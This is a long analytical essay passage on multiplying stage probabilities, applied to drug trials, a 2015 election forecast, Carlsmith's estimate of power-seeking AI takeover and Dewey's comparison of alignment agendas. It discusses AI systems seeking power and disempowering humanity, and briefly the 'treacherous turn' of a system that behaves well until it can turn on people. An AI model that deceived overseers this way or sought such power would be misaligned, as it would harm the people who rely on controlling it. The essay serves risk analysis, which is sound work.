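The drug data support the earlier argument that a chain's length is a poor guide to its chance of success. They also suggest that it is more useful to argue about alignment agendas by looking for evidence about particular links. Agenda E's weakest link was that its method still works on far more capable models, which had a 0.1 chance. If researchers found evidence that multiplied this chance by 2.6, as genetic support does for a drug in trials, E's overall chance would rise from 0.024 to about 0.062. E would then have a better chance than T, which was at 0.036, even though E's chain would be just as long as before.

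It is much harder to measure how much a clue improves the odds of success in alignment. Minikel and colleagues could calculate the 2.6 because they had thousands of programmes, including many failures, that had gone through the same standard phases. *Need for NAMs*, a systematic review, found 25 publications on failure rates among drugs that entered phase 1 from 1963 onward. No alignment agenda has yet been carried through on systems that are generally more capable than people, so there are no successes or failures at that stage to count. Researchers could collect such statistics for earlier links, such as how often a technique that works on one generation of models also works on the next. These statistics would be weaker evidence about the last step, because a much more capable model could defeat a technique in ways that earlier models could not, whereas a phase 3 trial tests the same drug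 in the same species as phase 2.

Alignment researchers also have no agreed stage from which to count an agenda's chance of success. Wong and colleagues note that people often put a drug's chance of approval at 1% to 3%, far below their own 13.8%, which counts only drugs that have entered phase 1. An agenda with a method already running on today's models is further along than one still looking for its basic definitions. Comparing one agenda's remaining chance of success with another's chance from the very beginning is unfair for the same reason as comparing those two drug figures.

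The drug statistics also mix scientific success with commercial decisions, and nobody can separate the two from the totals alone. A drug passes a phase only if the company decides to continue, and Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for stopping. Cancer is a crowded field, so some failed cancer drugs probably worked but would not have sold. If alignment researchers kept their own records, they could avoid this problem by recording whether a method worked separately from whether a developer wanted it.

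The vaccine figures run from 9.7% to 33.4%, even though they all come from databases of real trials with clearly defined phases. Someone estimating an alignment link with no past cases to go on should therefore give a wide range, because a single figure is likely to be off by a larger factor than the one separating the lowest and highest vaccine figures.

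## Multiplying stages: a 2015 election forecast and Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Drug companies can count how many drugs pass each phase, but an event that will happen only once has no such record. Forecasters therefore often list the steps that must all occur, guess a probability for each, and multiply them to get a conjunctive estimate. The estimate is right only if each guess assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and people find it hard to guess this way. Critics call the usual mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and ends up with an overall estimate that is far too low.

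### Six stages for Donald Trump

In the summer of 2015, the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to get through an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave him a 50% chance at best of passing each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put the overall chance at 2%. Morris (2016) recalls in *Fortune* that Silver's team compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed.

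By March 2016 Trump, the eventual nominee, had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers gave him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, or 25% overall. The market price implied something more like 80% for collecting enough delegates and 90% for getting through the endgame after that.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The 25% looks more like a mistake, although the markets had also seen months of news that Silver couldn't have known about. Raising the last two stages to a combined 75% would have lifted the original forecast only to 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7%. Silver later suggested that he should have started from 10–12%, which would have required about 62% for each of the first four stages as well. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger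 on what happened*, agrees with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model and had "acted like a pundit".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used the forecast as his main example of the fallacy. His most important objection was that Silver had probably used unconditional probabilities. Silver seems to have pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been beating his rivals for months. Yudkowsky added that knowing to use conditional probabilities is not enough, because people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see it happen.

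He also objected that people are reluctant to give high probabilities, so a forecaster can push almost any estimate towards zero by listing enough stages. This works even when the reader supplies the probabilities. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Readers who have learned to distrust overconfidence may be especially easy to fool, because a 90% probability for a late stage sounds rash even when it is correct.

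Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that an outcome may be reached by more than one route. If Trump could have won the nomination without passing one of the six stages, the product would have been the probability of only one way of winning. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but he had often seen the problem elsewhere.

### Hidden common causes

A jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. Each bean you draw, considered alone, has a one-third chance of being blue. Multiplying one hundred of these chances together gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, but the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is one third, because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be too.

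Most shared causes are less extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance in 2015 that Trump had much broader appeal than anyone realised, and that he would pass each stage with probability 0.9 if he did and 0.4 if he didn't. Each stage considered alone then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, so a forecaster could say that Trump had less than an even chance at every stage. But each success is evidence of broad appeal, which raises the probability of passing the next stage.

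| Stage | Considered alone | Given that he passed all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 58% |
| 4 | 45% | 68% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 6 | 45% | 83% |
| *Product* | *0.8%* | *5.7%* |

The correct answer is about seven times the naive one. A forecaster with these beliefs would also have given Trump a 64% chance after four stages, close to the market's 75%, without having thought him likely to win at the start.

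Stages can also affect each other directly. According to *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough that the Republican nomination rules favoured him. Surviving the early stages therefore made the later ones easier, whatever it revealed about his appeal. If his early victories had instead united the party behind a single rival, the later stages would have been harder, and multiplying the separate probabilities would have given an answer that was too high.

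### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate in AI safety comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote as a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind can make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks like science, strategy or persuasion. He broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

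- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
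- The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which some of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises alongside it.

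Small increases in the individual probabilities can double their product. If the first five each rose by about 15%, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10.4%. Carlsmith found that using low or high guesses for every premise gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and that his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and included a version with only three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), making them safe is much harder than making them attractive (35%), and they disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise version. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of stages hadn't affected him, because he had deliberately tried to make the two versions agree. He also pointed out that compressing an argument can mislead, because someone who assigns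 one number to "AI disempowers humanity" may forget how many things have to go wrong first.

### From 0.00002% to 77%

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, about the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with theirs and with those of four reviewers: the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

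| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 65% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
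| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| *Product* | *5%* | *44%* | *30%* | *0.4%* | *0.00002%* | *0.2%* |
| *Overall estimate given* | *5%* | *65%* | *30%* | *0.4%* | *0.00002%* | *1%* |

The six-part format clearly does not force everyone towards the same low number. Thorstad's estimate is tiny because he thinks two of the premises are nearly impossible, not because of small reductions at every stage. His answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment make his estimate about 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the other four premises together lower it by a further factor of about seven.

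Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, defends this kind of scepticism. Many advocates of the risk argue that power helps with almost any goal, so very capable systems will tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that, to support Carlsmith's conclusion, advocates have to show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. Since this dispute is about particular links, merging the six premises into three wouldn't help resolve it.

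In two columns, however, the overall estimate is well above the product. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Catastrophes that don't meet all six premises could explain part of Kokotajlo's gap. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products, even if every forecaster is consistent. Still, their fivefold gap is what we would expect if multiplying stage by stage led people to underestimate the total probability.

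### Which side gets the conjunction

The highest of the twelve estimates came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies in between. Soares worried that Carlsmith's estimate mostly reflected its multi-stage format.

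Soares then tested himself by working quickly through all six premises. He gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of 69%. Doubling the number of stages had lowered his estimate by about a tenth, even though he was warning about this very problem and had given two premises 100%. But his total was still more than thirteen times Carlsmith's on the same six premises. The two disagreed mainly about what would happen. Soares expected powerful AI sooner, and he expected society to waste any early warnings.

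Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares didn't think this helped, because the restated version was disjunctive, meaning that humanity survives if any one of several things happens. Giving six such things middling probabilities pushes the chance of survival up towards 63/64. He suggested writing survival as a conjunction too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

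Anyone who accepted both that number and Carlsmith's 5% would leave 72.5% unaccounted for, since the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. The format has therefore distorted at least one of the estimates. Carlsmith suspected the conjunction for survival, because humanity could survive without all three of Soares's conditions. This is Yudkowsky's point about alternative routes, applied to the pessimists' argument. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or a good one might succeed in less than 20 years.

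Lifland also objected that Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to imagine one AI system, or a few, and ask whether those would cause a disaster. He argued that it is safer to ask how humanity could reach a stable situation in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, much as a board-game player looks for positions she can expect to win from. If such a situation is hard to reach, very high probabilities of disaster may be justified, though they feel overconfident to someone looking at one step at a time.

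Suppose that 20 developers could each build a dangerous system, and that each has an independent 10% chance of deploying one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A reader who pictures a typical developer might estimate the premise's probability at closer to 10%. Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where no one deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the overall chance of a good future would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

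Conversely, a forecaster can make an outcome look likely by listing many ways for it to happen and slightly overestimating each. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, but at 5% each they give only 40%. People rarely write this calculation down. They usually just call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a high probability.

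### Reviewers who agree on one premise tend to agree on others

A writer on the forum LessWrong later found that reviewers' answers were correlated for most pairs of premises. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that AI systems would succeed in taking over once they tried. The writer suggested that general beliefs influence several answers. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in what AI systems can do will probably think both that safety techniques will stop working and that a takeover would be easy.

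The writer also warned readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. The data covered only eleven reviewers, the correlations were not independent of each other, and Soares had grouped some premises together, so the writer had to spread his answers over them. Correlation between people is also not quite the same as correlation between events, but it matters to anyone who isn't sure which reviewer to believe.

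If a reader thinks Kokotajlo and Garfinkel are equally likely to have the right numbers, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be 22%, the average of Kokotajlo's 44% and Garfinkel's 0.4%. If she instead averages their answers premise by premise, she gets roughly 54%, 85%, 45%, 70%, 63% and 87%, which multiply to about 8%. That is too low because every premise that comes true is evidence for Kokotajlo's numbers. Once the first five have come true, she should be about 99% sure that his numbers are the better ones, and should use his answer for the sixth.

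This may be why people find it hard to condition properly. It is easy to suppose that a particular event has happened, but much harder to suppose that you have been wrong several times in a row and that someone whose reasoning you don't follow has been right. You would then have to give that person's view more weight on the next question, even if you still saw nothing wrong with your own.

Carlsmith accepted that some such cause could link his premises, but he wasn't sure what it was, since the difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidates included a very fast rise in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. When a common cause is known, Carlsmith recommended making it a separate premise. In Silver's forecast, that would mean first asking whether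 Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win in each case.

### In defence of multiplying

Several people have replied that multiplication itself can't be the problem, because the product rule is exact whether or not the events are independent. If the product is too low, either an input is too low or the list includes a step that the outcome doesn't need. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. That prediction does require several unlikely events, and it would be a mistake to raise the estimate just because multiplying made it small.

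Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, draws on experience to defend the method. Yudkowsky had singled out as an especially bad case of the fallacy Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope that future technology can revive them, would work. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would prove too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would almost certainly have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes and found them negligible. He admitted that his first attempt contained so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

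Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely use the same method. They estimate what share of people get through each step between seeing an advertisement and buying something, multiply the shares, and do much better than by guessing the total. But a business can count how many of the people who reach a step go on to the next, so its rates are automatically conditional, just as the success rates of drugs are. The example shows that multiplying works with good inputs, but it is much weaker evidence that people can guess those inputs for events that have never happened.

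People can also misjudge the total when they guess it directly. In a 1974 article on how people judge uncertain events, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973. She asked people which of two events they would rather bet on. One choice was between drawing a red marble from a bag in which half were red and drawing a red marble seven times in a row, replacing it each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷), against 50% for the single draw. Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, although that bet had a 52% chance.

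Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of a single step, such as 90%, and don't adjust it far enough, so they overestimate the chance that every step in a series will go right. This makes plans for new products too optimistic, because each step looks likely. As Kaufman notes, listing the steps is a good way to avoid this optimism.

So a guess at the whole tends to be too high, and a product of guesses at the parts tends to be too low. We can't tell from these findings which error is larger for a given forecast. The marbles had known, independent probabilities, and the bets differed by only two percentage points, so a small misjudgment was enough to make people choose the wrong bet. A forecaster can at least make both estimates. If they differ by a factor of five, as the superforecasters' did, she should look for the step that causes the difference before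 she trusts either number.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took the method further, with ten steps needed for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to making AI learn faster than people do, 16% to getting its running cost below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a huge expansion of chip and power production. The other five steps were avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions, each given between 70% and 95%. The product is 0.4%. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that they conditioned properly and left room for alternative routes. Conditioning lowered some of their numbers because, in their view, progress towards such AI makes war and regulation more likely.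 One online critic argued that anyone who multiplies six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of badly underestimating the total, because each guess is harder than the last. But he reached that figure by multiplying six middling probabilities himself. In 2026 the forecast still has 17 years to run. Someone who now thinks that the algorithms and fast learning are as good as certain would get 1.7% from the other eight steps, or 10% if she thought the same of the running cost. She would then need to reconsider the rest, since meeting all three conditions so early would leave more time and probably more money for building robots and chip factories.

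### The effect on alignment agendas

An impact chain for an alignment agenda is also a conjunctive estimate, so all of this applies to it. In the theoretical agenda T, for example, the 0.4 chance that a correct formal account would fit the systems developers build was conditional on theorists having found such an account. A sceptic who asks instead whether any neat theory is likely to fit today's messy systems might say 0.2. That would lower T's whole chain from 0.036 to 0.018, below the empirical agenda E at 0.024. But finding the account and fitting it to real systems may both depend on whether intelligent systems follow simple principles, so if theorists find one, the sceptic should become more hopeful that it will fit.

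A chain can also omit alternative routes to success. If engineers could get a useful training method from an account that is only roughly correct, T's chain leaves out part of T's chance of success. Comparing the agendas fairly requires looking for such routes in both.

The number of links used to describe a chain can also decide the ranking. Suppose an evaluator cautiously takes 10% off the true probability of every link. With five links for T and four for E, the chains come out at 0.021 and 0.016, so T still leads. The discounts on adoption and survival, which both chains share, cancel out. Now suppose a critic describes the links specific to T in more detail, so that T's chain has ten links while E's still has four. The true probabilities of T's links still multiply to 0.036, but the evaluator now takes off 10% ten times and gets 0.013, which puts E ahead.

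The loss would be smaller if an evaluator were willing to assign 99% to a step that is almost certain given the earlier ones. Soares came close to doing this and still lost a tenth of his estimate. An agenda whose critics have listed every way it could fail will therefore tend to get a lower estimate than one nobody has examined as closely, even if both are equally likely to succeed.

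## Open Philanthropy's 2017 comparison of agent theory with learning from humans

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a rough probability that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) alignment agenda would be useful. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, wanted a mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making before anyone built very powerful AI. Dewey thought that training AI systems to reason the way people do looked more promising. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, and several other researchers replied in the comments. The exchange is a good test of how to compare agendas fairly because Dewey gave probabilities for MIRI's agenda but not for the one he preferred.

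### The two agendas

MIRI called its agenda "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. Its researchers hoped to describe the basic parts of reasoning so completely that they could combine them into a full account of how an ideal AI system should reason, leaving efficiency aside. One open problem was logical uncertainty. A system may have all the information that settles a mathematical question but not enough time to work out the answer, and ordinary probability theory doesn't specify how confident it should be in the meantime. Another open problem was how a system could reason reliably about a successor that it couldn't simulate because the successor had far more computing power.

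Dewey understood the case for HRAD to be that people may be unable to intervene once AI systems become capable enough, that even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic, and that developers will probably make many such mistakes if they have no satisfying account of how a system should reason. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would supply the missing account.

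The alternative he preferred drew heavily on work by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Christiano argued that it wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes, since even a vague one is enough to tell that the user doesn't want to be killed. To get beyond human ability, a person would spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI would then spend an hour on a task and train its own successor the same way.

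### From 25% to 10%

Dewey tentatively gave a 25% probability that HRAD would be applicable to early advanced AI systems. He was also worried that few AI researchers outside MIRI had become advocates for it. Given both concerns, he thought there was about a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems by the time advanced AI became possible, if they did relatively little other alignment research. Accounting for that other research lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the figure that mattered for decisions.

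The other percentage, 75%, is Dewey's confidence that other research, especially learning from humans, looks more promising than HRAD. Someone could be that confident in the ranking and still expect both to fail. Dewey's 10% is half his 20%, which implies that if mature HRAD would help on its own, there is about an even chance that it would still help after a reasonable amount of other research. He didn't get the 10% by multiplying 20% by the remaining 25%, which would have given 5%.

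All these figures assume that HRAD reaches maturity, and Dewey gave no probability for that. If the chance were 30%, for example, his 10% estimate would fall to 3%. He made no similar series of estimates for learning from humans. He had high credence that something in that general area would work, but he described his arguments for it as loose.

The drop from 20% to 10% reflects overlap between the agendas rather than another way for HRAD to fail. This overlap reduces what each agenda adds. Christiano put the chance that his own approach could work at about 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that success with either agenda would be enough and that the two succeed independently. Mature HRAD then adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the overall chance of success, and learning from humans adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Comparing HRAD's 0.1 with the full 0.5 for learning from humans subtracts the overlap from HRAD alone.

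### Which difficulties belong to HRAD

Most of Dewey's objections were to two steps in HRAD's chain that learning from humans doesn't need. The first is that the theory must describe the systems developers build. Dewey couldn't find any case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped someone design or repair an AI system. The closest existing examples were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses this method to choose its actions. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a source of inspiration. He thought that someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing useful about how the network could fail.

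The second is that the theory must still work when approximated. An exact method could easily be too slow for any practical system. Engineers would then have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on this question.

Dewey treated the shortage of advocates for HRAD as evidence about its applicability, reasoning that more AI researchers would have taken an interest if the theory fitted systems like today's. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five HRAD papers, and came away with the impression that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. The shortage of advocates is not a separate link in the chain to impact, because HRAD could work without being popular. Multiplying HRAD's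 chances by a factor for unpopularity would count the same doubt twice.

Both agendas face other difficulties. Dewey gave unforeseen problems as a reason he was not more confident in learning from humans, but such problems could also cause HRAD to fail. In the comments, Christiano argued that ideal methods of induction have reliability problems much like those of neural networks. He added that both agendas require someone to break thinking down into small steps, and that both eventually need an account of what people would want if they had reflected for longer. He suggested that researchers concentrate on these shared difficulties.

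A commenter objected that at least one of these difficulties was shared only in name. MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely rewrite its own code, while Christiano wanted to organise many copies of a short-lived human reasoner into something more capable, and these looked like different problems. Commenters also disagreed about whether safe systems could compete with careless ones. One thought this problem was equally bad for both agendas, while another thought HRAD might avoid it by drawing mainstream research towards designs that people understand. Until someone settles these disputes, we can't treat either difficulty as shared and leave it out of the comparison.

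### Both chains to the same end point

The table follows each agenda from unfinished research to safer deployed systems. A dagger marks an illustrative number that doesn't come from Dewey.

| Link | HRAD | Learning from humans |
|---|---|---|
| The research matures in time | 0.3† | 0.8† |
| It applies to the systems that developers build | 0.25 | 0.95† |
| It significantly helps researchers align those systems | 0.8 | 0.5† |
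| *Product of the links above* | *0.06* | *0.38* |
| Developers adopt the result | 0.5† | 0.5† |
| The safer system survives competition | 0.6† | 0.6† |
| *Whole chain* | *0.018* | *0.114* |

HRAD's 0.8 is Dewey's 20% divided by his 25%. He didn't split his estimate this way, and the true split could be different because the 20% also reflects the shortage of advocates. His 25% covers both whether the theory describes real systems and whether it still holds when approximated.

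On these numbers, learning from humans is about six times as likely to succeed as HRAD. Dewey's 20% for HRAD leaves out three of its five links, because it starts after the research has matured and stops before adoption. Comparing that 20% with the 0.114 for the full learning-from-humans chain would make HRAD appear to be ahead.

The ranking depends heavily on the probability that learning from humans would align systems far more capable than the people training them. If that probability fell from 0.5 to below about 0.08, HRAD would lead even with its own numbers unchanged. According to Christiano, MIRI thought his approach obviously couldn't work, which would put its estimate in that range. Dewey suspected that he and MIRI might disagree more about the alternatives to HRAD than about HRAD itself. If so, more work on HRAD's probabilities would do little to settle the disagreement, and Dewey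 had not written a chain for learning from humans.

### Soares on how theory helps

Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasoning fairly well, but he described a different route from theory to practice. He worried about early design choices that look small but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He didn't expect developers to need a system that was free of bugs or proven safe. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but couldn't find a way to fix it in time.

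On this account, theory helps designers see which tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress. Soares's examples were Claude Shannon's theory of information, Alan Turing's theory of computation, and the mathematics of probability and causation. Machine learning engineers use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods even when no system carries out the ideal calculation. Soares hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using.

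Another commenter drew an analogy to software in which several processes change the same data at once. Programmers often get this wrong, so computer scientists developed temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". Temporal logic doesn't help with speed or screen layout, but it makes one dangerous part of the design much easier to get right.

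These replies weaken Dewey's objection that nobody had used a complete axiomatic description, because a partial one might be enough, but the theory would still need to fit real systems. Critics have since argued that researchers are unlikely to find a precise theory of intelligence, and that a looser one may clear up some confusion without generalising well enough to support important conclusions about the systems people are building. A supporter could answer with an HRAD result that had already helped someone understand a present-day system. Dewey said that attempts to use HRAD in this way were most likely to make him more optimistic.

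### Fewer critics, fewer known problems

One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because it was less mature and had faced less criticism. The commenter estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Dewey's account supports this worry. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down better arguments for HRAD, on top of the outside reviews, but he noted that very little work had gone into some of the main uncertainties about learning from humans.

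The same commenter saw a similar imbalance in how Open Philanthropy made grants. All four technical advisers on its 2016 grant to MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and two of them worked at OpenAI. OpenAI received its own grant, apparently without comparable advice from people sceptical of machine learning. Another commenter replied that one of those two advisers was Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone else outside the organisation.

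Christiano accepted the basic point about scrutiny but thought the concreteness of his own plan offset it. He was already writing code for parts of the plan, and a concrete plan is easier to criticise. He thought MIRI's account of human values had avoided some of the objections raised to his own mainly because it was too vague. The number of known objections to an agenda therefore depends on how many people have looked for them and how precisely its supporters have stated it, as well as on how many problems it has.

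Suppose, with invented numbers, that agenda A has 10 serious difficulties, of which critics have found 8, and agenda B has 15, of which critics have found 5. Researchers have an 80% chance of overcoming each difficulty. Counting only the known difficulties, A's chance of success is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and B's is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Counting all of them, A's chance is 11% and B's is 3.5%. B therefore appears about twice as likely as A to succeed when it is actually about a third as likely.

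One way to correct this bias against well-examined agendas is to add a link to each chain for undiscovered problems, and to give that link a lower probability of holding in the less examined agenda. The rate at which critics are still finding new objections suggests how low that probability should be. In this case, the commenter saw a hint that the search wasn't over in notes that Christiano had added to one of his articles. The commenter took them to mean that during 2016 Christiano had come to see other parts of his plan as harder than the problem he had first thought most serious.

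But a well-examined agenda shouldn't be rated higher just for its age. Years of attention should produce solutions as well as objections, and if capable people have known about a difficulty for a decade without making progress, that is good evidence that the link is weak.

### Long reasoning without checks

The best argument for distrusting a long chain is that errors accumulate when people don't check them against reality. The AI researcher Conor Leahy has argued that people are very bad at long abstract reasoning without regular contact with the world. A plan that runs from definitions through theorems to the design of a superintelligence might therefore deserve little trust, even if every step looks sound to the person taking it.

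Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, accepts that his field runs almost no experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment next. He thinks that powerful agents, which don't exist yet, would be too dangerous to build just for a test, and that today's models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. In his view, researchers lack understanding of facts they already have. He compares the work to Turing's development of the theory of computation, which he doubts required experiments.

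A commenter on Altair's essay argued that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the great majority that didn't. The commenter added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, because attempts to formalise many other intuitive ideas have failed. The main point was that researchers can already study humans, who are at least partly agents, and can test language models cheaply. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. Another reader defended theory by citing Einstein's thought experiments and Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of hereditary material. The commenter replied that scientists came to rely on such ideas only after testing them in experiments and discarding the ones that failed.

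We can separate the effect of length from the effect of missing checks with some invented numbers. If each step of an argument has a 90% chance of being right, three unchecked steps are all right 73% of the time and ten are all right 35% of the time. If a test after each of the ten steps catches four errors in five, and the researcher corrects them, each step ends up right 98% of the time and the whole argument 82% of the time. The ten-step argument with tests is then more reliable than the three-step argument without them. Length does harm mainly when checks are missing, and even then the harm depends on how much reasoning lies between checks, not on how many steps it is divided into.

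Mathematical proofs fit this pattern. A proof can run to hundreds of steps and still be reliable because other mathematicians can check each one, so HRAD's theorems are probably not its weak point. Mathematics can't check whether the definitions fit real AI systems, and Dewey had already given that link a 25% chance. Missing feedback is a good reason for a low estimate there, but also discounting the whole chain for its length would count the same problem twice.

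Two of Altair's other examples also had more feedback than they first seem to. He notes that cosmologists worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right. But cosmologists could compare their theories with telescope observations, and the physicists had measured in smaller experiments how uranium behaves. A theory of agents could get similar support without a dangerous test if it made correct predictions about current models.

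Learning from humans also has an unchecked step. Developers can test whether a present-day model reasons in ways that people approve of, but not whether the method will still work in a system much more capable than the people judging it. Dewey was fairly sure that some failures wouldn't show up in earlier systems, in particular the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. But he thought it more likely than not that at least some informative failures would appear early. Better feedback therefore gives learning from humans a clear advantage in its early steps and a much smaller one in its last step.

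### What happened to the two agendas

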